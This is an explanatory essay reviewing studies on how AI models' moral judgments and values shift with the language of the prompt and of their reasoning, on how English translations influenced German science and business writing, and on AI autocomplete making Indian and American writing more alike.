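*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes how a model judged a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for only six months. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when the story was in English but supported the parents when it was in Chinese.

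A model given a story in Chinese normally also writes its reasoning in Chinese, so the language of the story or the language of the reasoning could have changed the verdict. To separate the two, Li and colleagues also had models read in one language and reason in the other. They used 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgment, which they rewrote as first-person stories in the Reddit style. AI models translated each set into the other language. The prompt told the model being tested that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who "thinks exclusively" in that language, and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly.

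They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't produce separate reasoning. The table shows how often Baidu's Ernie 4.5 condemned the narrator of a Reddit story.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
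| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the share of narrators a model condemns when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. The effect of each language is the average size of the change when only that language changes:

reasoning effect = ½ ( |*Y*(en, zh) − *Y*(en, en)| + |*Y*(zh, zh) − *Y*(zh, en)| )

story effect = ½ ( |*Y*(zh, en) − *Y*(en, en)| + |*Y*(zh, zh) − *Y*(en, zh)| )

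For Ernie, the reasoning effect is the average of 21.2 and 26.5, or about 24 percentage points, and the story effect is the average of 2.5 and 2.8, or less than 3. Ernie is an extreme case. For Claude Sonnet 4, both effects were below 3 points on the Reddit stories. The next table gives averages for the nine models and the share of individual verdicts that changed.

| | Reddit: story language | Reddit: reasoning language | Chinese set: story language | Chinese set: reasoning language |
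|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share condemned (points) | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Individual verdicts changed | 18.3% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 13.1% |

By the first measure, the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language. By the second, they matter about equally on the Reddit stories, and the story language matters slightly more on the Chinese ones. The measures differ because verdicts can change in both directions. If a model newly condemns nine narrators and excuses nine it had condemned before, 18 verdicts have changed but the share condemned is the same. Translating the story seems to change verdicts in both directions, so the changes largely cancel out. Changing the reasoning language changes them mostly in one direction, as the argument for convergence requires.

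The exact averages are uncertain. Applying the formulas to the rates that Li and colleagues list for each model gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and a story effect of 7.2 points for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 points for the Chinese ones. At least one row of their list looks wrong, since Grok 4's rate rises by 19 points between two conditions even though only 12% of its verdicts reportedly changed. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, but "twice as large" is only approximate.

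### More lenient in Chinese

The models were more lenient than people to begin with. On average they condemned 39.6% of the Reddit narrators, while Reddit users condemned 53.6%. In the Chinese set, the models condemned 29.7% of the narrators and people condemned 50%. When both the story and the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, nine of the 13 models became more lenient on the Reddit stories and 12 of 13 on the Chinese ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which kept reasoning in English, were among the four that became harsher on the Reddit stories. This would fit with reasoning in Chinese causing the increase in leniency, but both models became slightly more lenient on the Chinese set.

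Leniency here means taking the narrator's side, which may mean judging the other people in the story more harshly. If a Chinese speaker and an English speaker each describe the same quarrel to a model in their own language, the model is somewhat more likely to tell the Chinese speaker that they did nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues also looked at which moral concerns influenced the verdicts. Five AI models scored each story from −2 to +2 on six concerns taken from a revision of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care, loyalty and authority. Li and colleagues then fitted, for each model and condition,

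log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = β₀ + Σ β*ₖ* *mₖ*

where *P* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator and *mₖ* is the story's score on concern *k*. Each weight β*ₖ* measures how much a concern affects the verdict, and β₀ measures how ready the model is to condemn anyone. Between languages β₀ moved considerably, but the ranking of the weights stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities in Chinese, only more leniently.

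The correlation between rankings may slightly overstate how stable they are. For the Reddit stories, the weight for care was between about −0.7 and −1.3 for every model in every condition, while the weights for family authority stayed within 0.3 of zero. If one concern is always at the same end of the ranking, the rankings will correlate fairly well even if the other concerns change places.

The reasons could also differ greatly in individual cases. One Reddit user is putting up a sister's family, who lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts, and asks the sister and her husband to stop showering together. In English, a model called this an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress, but in Chinese it said that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the post suggests that the family is Chinese.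 The model was adapting its judgment to a culture inferred from the language or the prompt, and it might do the same for a Chinese speaker in Toronto asking about Canadian in-laws. Li and colleagues picked this example because the verdict changed along with the moral concerns, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Other explanations for the shift

The Chinese stories differed slightly from the originals because the AI translators had been told to adapt them culturally where appropriate. In one story, they replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message with WeChat. Such details could themselves lead a model to apply Chinese norms, so Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit part with Google Translate. Among the eight models that completed it, the reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the story effect 3.4, close to the original figures. The overall shift toward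 leniency shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, though this difference could be due to chance.

Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story, and Ernie never followed it on the Chinese set. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the story effect was 3.5, so the ratio was about 1.5 rather than 2.

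Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, counted in characters. Much of the difference is because a Chinese character holds more information than a Latin letter, but the reasoning may also have been less careful, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Li and colleagues did not compare reasoning of matched length, so less careful reasoning remains a possible explanation for the lenient verdicts.

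The models may also have been playing a role, since the prompt told them they were native Chinese speakers. To check this, Li and colleagues asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the principles they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen, and from 12% to 8% for Claude. With only 30 stories, the reductions for Qwen and Claude appear to be one story each, so it is hard to say how much of the effect a user could remove by asking for consistency.

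Li and colleagues also compare the effect to people's tendency to judge moral dilemmas somewhat differently in a foreign language. The comparison fits badly because Ernie, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, all made by Chinese companies, became the most lenient when the Reddit stories and reasoning switched to Chinese, which should be less foreign to them than to American models.

None of these checks can show whose values the models were moving toward, because that would require Chinese and American people to judge the same stories. The Reddit figure comes from people who chose to comment on the forum, and the Chinese figure comes from the answers marked correct in the original test. Li and colleagues also tested only one pair of languages, so the leniency might come from using Chinese in particular or from using any language other than English.

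### Value surveys in English

Researchers can compare models with people by giving both the same survey of values. In the best-known early comparison, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), five GPT models answered ten questions that people in 107 countries and territories had answered, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The updated study covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Researchers use the ten answers to place a country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

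All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues prompted the models only in English, so they could not tell whether the models would have expressed different values in another language, such as Arabic.

When told to respond as an average person born and living in Jordan, GPT-4o gave answers within 0.36 units of real Jordanians' answers. Instructions of this kind brought its answers closer to those of real people for 71% of countries and territories, but for Finland they increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43 units. A mediator that tries to adapt to each user's nationality could likewise misjudge some users' values.

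### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested many more languages but a narrower kind of judgment. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, which differ, for instance, in age, number or social status. An earlier online experiment had collected some 40 million human answers to such dilemmas. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate to put 460 scenarios into 107 languages, then compared the answers of 19 models, the latest from 2024, with the preferences of each language's speakers.

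Most of the models agreed poorly with people. Agreement varied by language but was not generally worse in languages with little text online. So the models' answers shifted with language, but not reliably toward the preferences of its speakers. Some of the variation may come from Google Translate, although raters checked translations in 44 of the languages.

### Whether Chinese prompts get Chinese values

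In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) make the strongest claim that models take on the culture of the language they are using. They gave GPT-4 and Ernie 3.5 psychological tests on which Chinese and American people tend to differ, 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. Dolan (2026) describes several of these tests in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In one, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with, for example, family or colleagues, and the circles they chose overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese. In another, they explained people's behaviour more by circumstances when prompted in Chinese and more by personality when prompted in English.

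The shift affected advice too. When asked to choose a slogan for an insurance company, GPT-4 leaned toward "Your family's future, your promise" if the prompt was in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" if it was in English. Telling it in English that it was an average person born and living in China had much the same effect as writing in Chinese.

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this. They tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Ernie 4.5, on 30 to 60 items in each of their four main experiments, where Lu and colleagues had used 4 to 21. Prompt language had almost no overall effect. It affected a few models on particular tests, but none consistently. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the reply.

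In the reply's test about explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". According to Lu and colleagues, that instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it would hide the difference the test was meant to detect. The other experiments did not have this problem, but they also found little. Sun and Wang also wrote their own items, because they could not get the originals, and asked the models to justify each rating. The effect may have faded in newer models, or it may depend on the exact items. Researchers could find out by running both sets of items on both generations of models.

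A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict these tendencies either. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that the American ones often scored higher on signs of holistic thinking, the style psychologists associate with China.

### Twenty models closer to Americans

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with thousands of people from both countries. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered a questionnaire on moral foundations and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The models answered in both English and Chinese, and as an American, as a Chinese person and with no stated nationality.

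Haslett and colleagues standardized each respondent's ratings so that a habit of giving high or low numbers would not affect the comparison. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each person's. On both questionnaires, all 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese people. The difference was barely smaller for models made in China.

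Like the American participants, the models found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment harder. On the moral questionnaire, care contributed most to the difference, and leaving out the care questions reduced the difference by about a third. The models and the Americans rated care highly, while the Chinese participants rated it about average. Haslett and colleagues suggest that this could come from training models to be harmless, since care on the questionnaire is largely about avoiding harm. The large share of English on the web may also contribute, and some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American ones.

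The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, which suggests that the measure somewhat favours Americans regardless of whose answers are compared with theirs. The World Values Survey did not have this problem. However, the bias on the questionnaire was much larger for the models than for the average Chinese answers.

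### Nine languages and corruption

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) proposes that models' moral verdicts differ between languages because people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions write about bribery and tax evasion differently, and models learn this from their writing. If so, a model should be more forgiving of such acts in Bengali than in Danish.

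Six models rated the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages. When the scenarios only implied an institutional problem, the ratings diverged more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas. In some of these scenarios, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese and more permissive in Hindi and Bengali. The ratings showed no such extra divergence when the scenarios openly mentioned institutions, for example an informal payment to an official for a permit. Powdthavee suggests that safety training leads models to respond to words such as "government official" with the same cautious answer in every language.

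The evidence for this explanation is thin. The main planned comparison, between openly stated and implied problems, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), and neither was the correlation between differences in ratings and differences in the quality of institutions (*r* = 0.16). The pattern became clearer only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a choice made after seeing the results. Answers in Chinese were close to those in Danish, although China's and Denmark's institutions differed most in quality of any pair in the study.

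The differences were also small. For the scenarios with implied problems, the standard deviation across the nine languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points on the five-point scale. The differences were smallest in scenarios about choosing relatives over better-qualified people, which is surprising because one might expect cultures to disagree about nepotism.

Prompting in Chinese can have a more obvious effect on political questions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus more favourable to Beijing when answering in Chinese, and that a study in *Nature* linked such answers to Chinese state media in the training data. These answers move toward the government's position, which Chinese users may not share. A model could therefore give a Chinese user American views on divorce and official Chinese views on politics.

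### Varying by language and still favouring one culture

A model's values can change with the language of the prompt and still be closest to the same country's values in every language, so findings in these studies that seem to contradict each other can both be right. Suppose Americans rate the acceptability of divorce at 70 out of 100 on average, people in another country rate it at 30, and a model answers 68 in English and 60 in the other country's language (these figures are invented). A researcher who compared only the model's two answers would find that it adapts to the local culture, because its answer moves toward the local average. A researcher who compared the model's answers with people's would find it closer to Americans in both languages.

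In Haslett and colleagues' study, answering in the participants' own language raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042 on the World Values Survey. By a rough calculation, switching from English to Chinese would reduce the models' closeness to Americans from about 0.34 to 0.26, leaving about three quarters of the bias. Lu and colleagues compared a model's Chinese answers with its English ones, which can show a shift toward Chinese culture but not how far the model's answers remain from it.

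The remaining distance matters more for convergence. In the divorce example, the two groups of users differ by 40 points but receive answers only 8 points apart. If they adopted even a little of what they read, their views would move closer together, with nearly all of the movement in the second country. The effect would be only slightly stronger if the model gave everyone the same answer.

Language is also a poor guide to a user's culture. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) quotes Lu Doris Zhang, one of Lu's co-authors, on countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but most of the English in a model's training data was written elsewhere. A Singaporean who writes in English might get answers suited to an American, even if the model adapts well to the language of the prompt.

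A mediator with American values could still be useful if it described other people's values accurately. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models, the newest from early 2025, to predict how acceptable people in various countries find certain acts. The predictions correlated with real survey answers at 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The best models did much better overall, and Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 on the World Values Survey. So a model may be able to predict fairly well what people in another country think without applying this when someone asks for advice, and its predictions are least accurate for the people whose views differ most from those its own answers express.

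In a task closer to moderation, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, had 17 models judge, in 14 languages, whether the values in 4,750 answers to questions about public issues were appropriate. Accuracy differed considerably between languages and topics. For disputed issues, annotators had to check whether an answer respected local laws and feelings and whether it left out important perspectives. A model trained to do well on this test would learn to respect differences between cultures, but also to treat what is legal somewhere as a guide to what is appropriate there. The test measures agreement with these rules, so it can't show whether a model is closer to the values of one country or another.

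### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

These findings would matter little if a model's questionnaire answers were unrelated to its behaviour. People's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases, and called these gaps "moral hypocrisy". Chen and colleagues cite further studies in which models' behaviour differed systematically from their stated values.

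A related objection is that these questionnaires were not designed for software. A person who agrees with the statement "I respect decisions made by my group" has a group in mind. Sun and Wang point out that a model has no self or group for the statement to refer to, and may just produce the words that usually follow it. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how models translate Chinese political texts, also cites a warning against using human scales for AI without first checking that they measure the same thing in AI as in people.

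The questionnaires also require answers in an artificial form. Haslett and colleagues told models to reply with a single number, and five of the 20 refused to answer some of the survey's questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. In a real conversation, a model might discuss both sides of abortion or ask what the user thinks, and the number it would have chosen might never affect the reply.

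These are good reasons not to treat survey scores as predictions, but they don't make the bias harmless. The slogans and the advice about therapy are things people might actually ask for, and both changed with the language. Judging the Reddit stories is also closer to a mediator's work than answering a survey is, because the models had to weigh the facts of a particular quarrel. But they were given only one side's account, and they had to find the narrator right or wrong, which a tactful mediator would usually avoid.

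A link between the two kinds of evidence is missing. Researchers could ask the same models, in several languages, to answer a survey and to summarize and advise on a set of disputes. They could then check whether the models with the most American survey answers also give the most American advice. People from each culture would have to judge the advice without knowing which model wrote it.

No one appears to have repeated these tests with the leading models of late 2026. Li and colleagues' nine models date from 2025, as do most of the newest models in the survey comparisons. Haslett and colleagues note that larger and newer models tend to judge dilemmas more consistently across languages. If that trend has continued, users in different countries now get more similar answers, which makes it more important to know whether those answers are still closest to American values.

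## English science writing and its effect on German conventions

Even before AI, linguists could study whether people adopt the norms they meet in translations, because some readers, such as German readers of popular science, had read translated texts for decades. The magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* publishes translated articles from *Scientific American*, and German science writers can use these articles as a model.

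In 1999 Juliane House and colleagues at the University of Hamburg began a project to find out whether German authors were following that model. Nicole Baumgarten, Viktor Becher and Svenja Kranich worked on it. House's *Covert Translation, Language Contact, Variation and Change* (2006) illustrates the difference between the two traditions with a *Scientific American* article on HIV. The article opens with "Suppose you are a doctor in an emergency room" and asks what "you" can do for a patient who fears infection. In the German translation, a patient reports to an emergency room, and the question is what "the doctor" can do. The translator had applied House's cultural filter, so the reader was no longer cast as the doctor.

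House expected this filter to weaken as English gained prestige and translations became more common. Translators would begin to carry over English conventions instead of adapting texts to German ones, and German authors would then adopt the English conventions.

Two of these habits were addressing the reader and hedging, which means softening claims with words such as "may" and "perhaps". These words can also express real doubt. *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results* (Kranich and Bicsár, 2012) cites an experiment in which hedged texts were better at persuading readers to accept new ideas and made their authors seem warmer, although readers doubted the competence of authors who hedged too much.

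### Three sets of texts

The project compared English articles, their German translations, and articles that German authors wrote independently. For popular science, it collected all three from 1978–1982 and 1999–2002, about 500,000 words in total.

Researchers need the English originals to tell whether the translations are becoming more like English. They also need independent German articles to tell whether German itself is changing or only the way translators work. The independent articles aren't enough by themselves, because German authors might become more informal for reasons of their own. The best evidence for the hypothesis would be that translations move toward English first and German authors follow.

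House reported these changes between the two periods:

| Feature | Translations from English | Independent German articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns for writer and reader ("I", "we", "you") | Doubled, nearly to the English level | Doubled, but stayed well below the translations |
| Sentences opening with *und* ("and") | Rose above the English level | Rose less |
| Modal words (such as *vielleicht*, "perhaps") and particles | Rose | Rose, but stayed less common than in translations |
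| Linking adverbs such as *dafür* ("for that") | Hardly changed | Rose |

The pronouns and the opening *und* fit the hypothesis. The modal words and particles are harder to interpret, because House found no formal equivalents in English to compare them with. German authors came to use more linking adverbs, which does not fit the hypothesis, because these adverbs spell out how one statement relates to another and English tends to leave that to the reader. The evidence is fairly thin, since the translations from the earlier period come to only 37,830 words.

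Translations into other languages supported the hypothesis less. French translators of popular science and Spanish translators of business texts followed the English style much less closely than German translators did.

Becher, House and Kranich (2009) then looked more closely at two features in *Convergence and divergence of communicative norms through language contact in translation*. English writers often open a sentence with "But", while German writers traditionally put the equivalent word later. Between the two periods, translators nearly doubled their use of sentence-initial *aber* or *doch* (both "but") to translate "But", and German authors also began many more sentences this way. Modal verbs, which both languages use for hedging, showed no convergence. In Kranich's *To hedge or not to hedge*, the translations contained fewer hedges than the English originals but more than independent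 German articles, so translators carried over part of the English habit.

*How translations from English shape the genre of popular scientific writing*, a conference summary by Becher, House and Kranich from about the same time, still listed hedging among the features of German that English was changing. By the end of the project, its members had found only one case of an English habit spreading from translations to independent German articles, presumably the use of *aber* and *doch* to open sentences. They concluded that translation had only a marginal influence on German popular science.

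### Business articles and letters to shareholders

*Structural effects of English–German language contact in translation on concessive constructions* (Bisiada, 2016) repeated part of the research with articles from the *Harvard Business Review* and its German edition. The table gives the number of sentence-opening conjunctions per 100,000 words.

| | 1982–83 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| "But" in the English originals | 61.9 | 57.4 |
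| *Aber* or *doch* as a translation of that "But" | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| All opening *aber* and *doch* in independent German articles | 19.9 | 122.3 |

In the early 1980s, translators already used these openings more often than German authors did. Bisiada takes this as a sign that the habit began in translations, or at least through contact with English.

But the German authors then went far past the English level. If they had been copying English, they would probably have stopped near 60. Part of the excess arises because the German count includes every *aber* and *doch*, some of which would be "yet" or "however" in English. The 2008 figure is also based on only 108 sentences. Even so, a sixfold rise alongside a small change in the translations suggests that something besides translation contributed to the rise.

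A second finding from popular science did not hold for business texts. Translators had increasingly replaced subordinate clauses ("although it was late, we stayed") with coordinated ones ("it was late, but we stayed"). In the business translations, subordinating conjunctions fell from 63% to 43% of the translations of "although", "though", "even though" and "while". But German authors used such conjunctions more often in 2008 than in 1982–83.

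Letters to shareholders gave mixed results too. House reports that Claudia Böttger, another member of the project, compared German letters from 1999–2000 with letters from 2001–2002 and found that the later ones addressed more questions and commands to the reader. Translated letters changed in the same way, and generally more strongly. But Kranich and Bicsár found that translators of such letters kept closely to German conventions for hedging, the feature most clearly linked to politeness. When a DaimlerChrysler letter says "Perhaps that's why we have one of the lowest staff turnovers", for example, the "perhaps" makes the company sound less boastful.

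### When translation can change a language

Becher and colleagues suggest that a habit spreads from one language to another when bilingual people see an expression in each as equivalent in form and function. "But" and *aber* are close enough that a translator can put *aber* where the English has "but". The two languages differ more in how they express possibility and doubt, so translators have to rethink each hedge, and they tend to fall back on German habits when they do.

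Prestige probably matters as well. Baumgarten (2007), in *Converging conventions?*, assumed that writers elsewhere imitate English scientific style because they admire it. Popular science has a longer history in the United States than in Germany, which would make American articles a natural model. A German company writing to its shareholders has more reason to sound German.

Readers must also encounter enough translations, but volume alone isn't sufficient. Translations make up two-thirds of each issue of the *Harvard Business Review*'s German edition, yet its German authors did not adopt the translators' avoidance of subordinate clauses. Kotze, who studies translation as a form of language contact, holds that exposure to translated constructions may change a language if social conditions are favourable, but they may not be favourable very often. Twentieth-century Afrikaans and South African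 English show little sign of change through translation, apparently because translators knew the local norms well and followed them.

### Other explanations for the German changes

German authors may have picked up English conventions by reading English directly rather than through translations. Bisiada acknowledges that a collection of texts can't show whether a writer picked up a habit from translations or from the originals. House found that some companies had stopped translating their letters to shareholders and published them only in English, so in that genre direct reading was replacing translation. Comparing German authors who read a lot of English with others who read little would help separate the two causes.

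The genres were changing too. German popular science was becoming more entertaining, which gave writers a reason to address readers as "you" regardless of English influence. Böttger's letters came from before and after major changes in international accounting practice, which may have altered what companies needed to explain. Bisiada links the decline of subordinate clauses in translated business articles to the splitting of long sentences. A writer who divides "although it was late, we stayed" into two sentences will probably start the second with "But". None of these explanations requires an English model, and the project had no comparison group of German genres with few translations.

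### Words that AI models favour

AI produces far more text than a magazine's translators can, so lack of exposure is no longer much of an obstacle. Researchers have begun to measure, mostly in English, whether people adopt the words that AI models overuse.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that AI has affected the frequency of slightly over a thousand words in scientific papers, most strongly in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics. The affected words make up about 7% of the 14,484 common words the paper started from. The paper calls their number negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in its collection, but most of those must be names, technical terms and misspellings. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) separates changes of style from changes of topic by having AI paraphrase older papers. It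 attributes to AI part of the shift from plain, general words to more formal and specialized ones.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 languages, including German (*betonen* and *hervorheben*). Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. They became 15% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. In German they became 71% more common, one of the largest increases, but they became rarer in eight languages, including Japanese (−30%) and Korean (−22%).

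These words fit Becher and colleagues' condition well, since "emphasize" and *betonen* are easy to treat as equivalents. But the mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, and some of the later articles may have been AI output, so the results could have appeared without any journalist adopting the words. Juzek also cautions that the results don't mean the languages are becoming more alike overall. Models also don't all influence language in the same way. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's preferences correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but at only 0.46 with Gemini's.

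Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted AI's vocabulary, because they can't paste text into a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 episodes of largely unscripted English podcasts, in a dataset they have since extended to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. A little over a year after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate in science and technology podcasts. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as people came to recognize it as an AI word and newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common than estimated.

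Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Together with what happened to "delve", this supports the idea that people most easily adopt wording they don't notice. A recognizable AI style may be looked down on, unlike American science writing, which had prestige in Germany.

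A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker effect when it compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common, including "crucial", which fell by a quarter. Overall, use of the 20 words rose moderately.

### From vocabulary to manners

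As with *auch*, people can start using a word more or less often without changing their manners. None of these vocabulary studies tested translation or measured politeness.

Two other studies from 2026 are more relevant. *How To Do Things With Prompts* codes people's requests to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2025 for directness and politeness markers, though people may address a machine differently from a colleague. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, four AI models revised essays by people writing English as a second language. The originals contained about 17 reader-addressing pronouns per 1,000 words. All four models cut these pronouns and the questions to the reader, but hedges did not disappear uniformly. The essays also became more alike. If German authors learned from prose like this, they might address their readers less, the opposite of what House predicted from contact with English. However,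 the study did not measure how the essay writers wrote afterwards.

The Hamburg design could test for such uptake, with AI translations in place of human ones. The third set of texts would be hard to assemble, because few German articles published since 2022 are guaranteed to have been written without AI. Anderson and colleagues chose unscripted speech for this reason. German science podcasts could serve the same purpose, with episodes from before 2022 covering the earlier period.

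## Indian and American writers using the same AI suggestions

Comparing old and new magazine articles can't show how German authors would have written without English influence. An experiment comes closer, because researchers randomly assign people to write with or without AI. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) did this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had all been born in their country and had always lived there.

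### Four short texts in English

Each participant wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity or public figure, and one about a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow Geert Hofstede's "cultural onion", a model in which visible things such as food form the outer layers of a culture and values form its core. The email was meant to bring out these values.

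Suggestions appeared for 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without them. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o suggested up to ten more words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing. GPT-4o's prompt gave the topic but no country. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, but the suggestions adapted once a writer had typed something Indian.

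Participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions, mostly because they kept typing when the others appeared. But a single suggestion could make up a fifth of a 50-word text. On average, 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts came from the AI, compared with 42% in the Americans'.

### Time saved

With AI, the Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds (35%), and the Americans' fell from 232 to 161 seconds (30%). These reductions were not significantly different. Yet Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Americans wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted.

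This measure is misleading because it divides writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 30 words a minute, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, the first scores 15 and the second 7.5. Americans accepted fewer suggestions, so they could have scored higher even if the suggestions had saved nobody any time.

The evidence that Indians had to correct the AI more often is also weak. They changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test treated 100 random resamples of the same texts as new data. With only 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

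### How much more alike the texts became

To measure similarity, Agarwal and colleagues converted the texts into embeddings and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when neither group had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did, a moderate increase of 0.44 standard deviations. The reported *p*-value overstates the certainty of the result because the test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people.

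Cosine similarity can't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared texts that one group wrote with AI to texts that the other wrote without it. Using AI brought Indians' texts closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The shift was apparently larger for the Indians, though the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. The Indians also accepted more of the AI's text, which may explain part of the difference.

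Texts within each country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. This suggests both groups were moving toward GPT-4o's habits, as in the example of the intermediary that writes every refusal at 0.8. If those habits are closer to American ones, Indians' writing would have to change more to match them. Comparing the texts with some written by GPT-4o alone would help test this.

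A second method was to train a classifier to tell from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. The classifier was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it, so most texts were still recognizably Indian or American. For emails, however, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly better than the roughly 55% it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian".

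The emails are the most relevant to politeness, and they do not mention festivals such as Diwali or Thanksgiving that would reveal the writer's country. They are therefore better evidence of a change in style than another test the researchers ran, in which accuracy still fell when the classifier saw only a small random part of each embedding. The researchers argue that so small a part was unlikely to record which festival or food a text was about. But embeddings spread such information over many of their numbers, so a random part can still contain it. The email result rests on only 118 emails, and it does not show what changed in them because nobody counted apologies or indirect requests.

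Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries, and the reduction was significant only for the Americans. Without AI, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did, but this difference disappeared when they used AI because the Indians' vocabulary became more varied.

### Diwali, biryani and film stars

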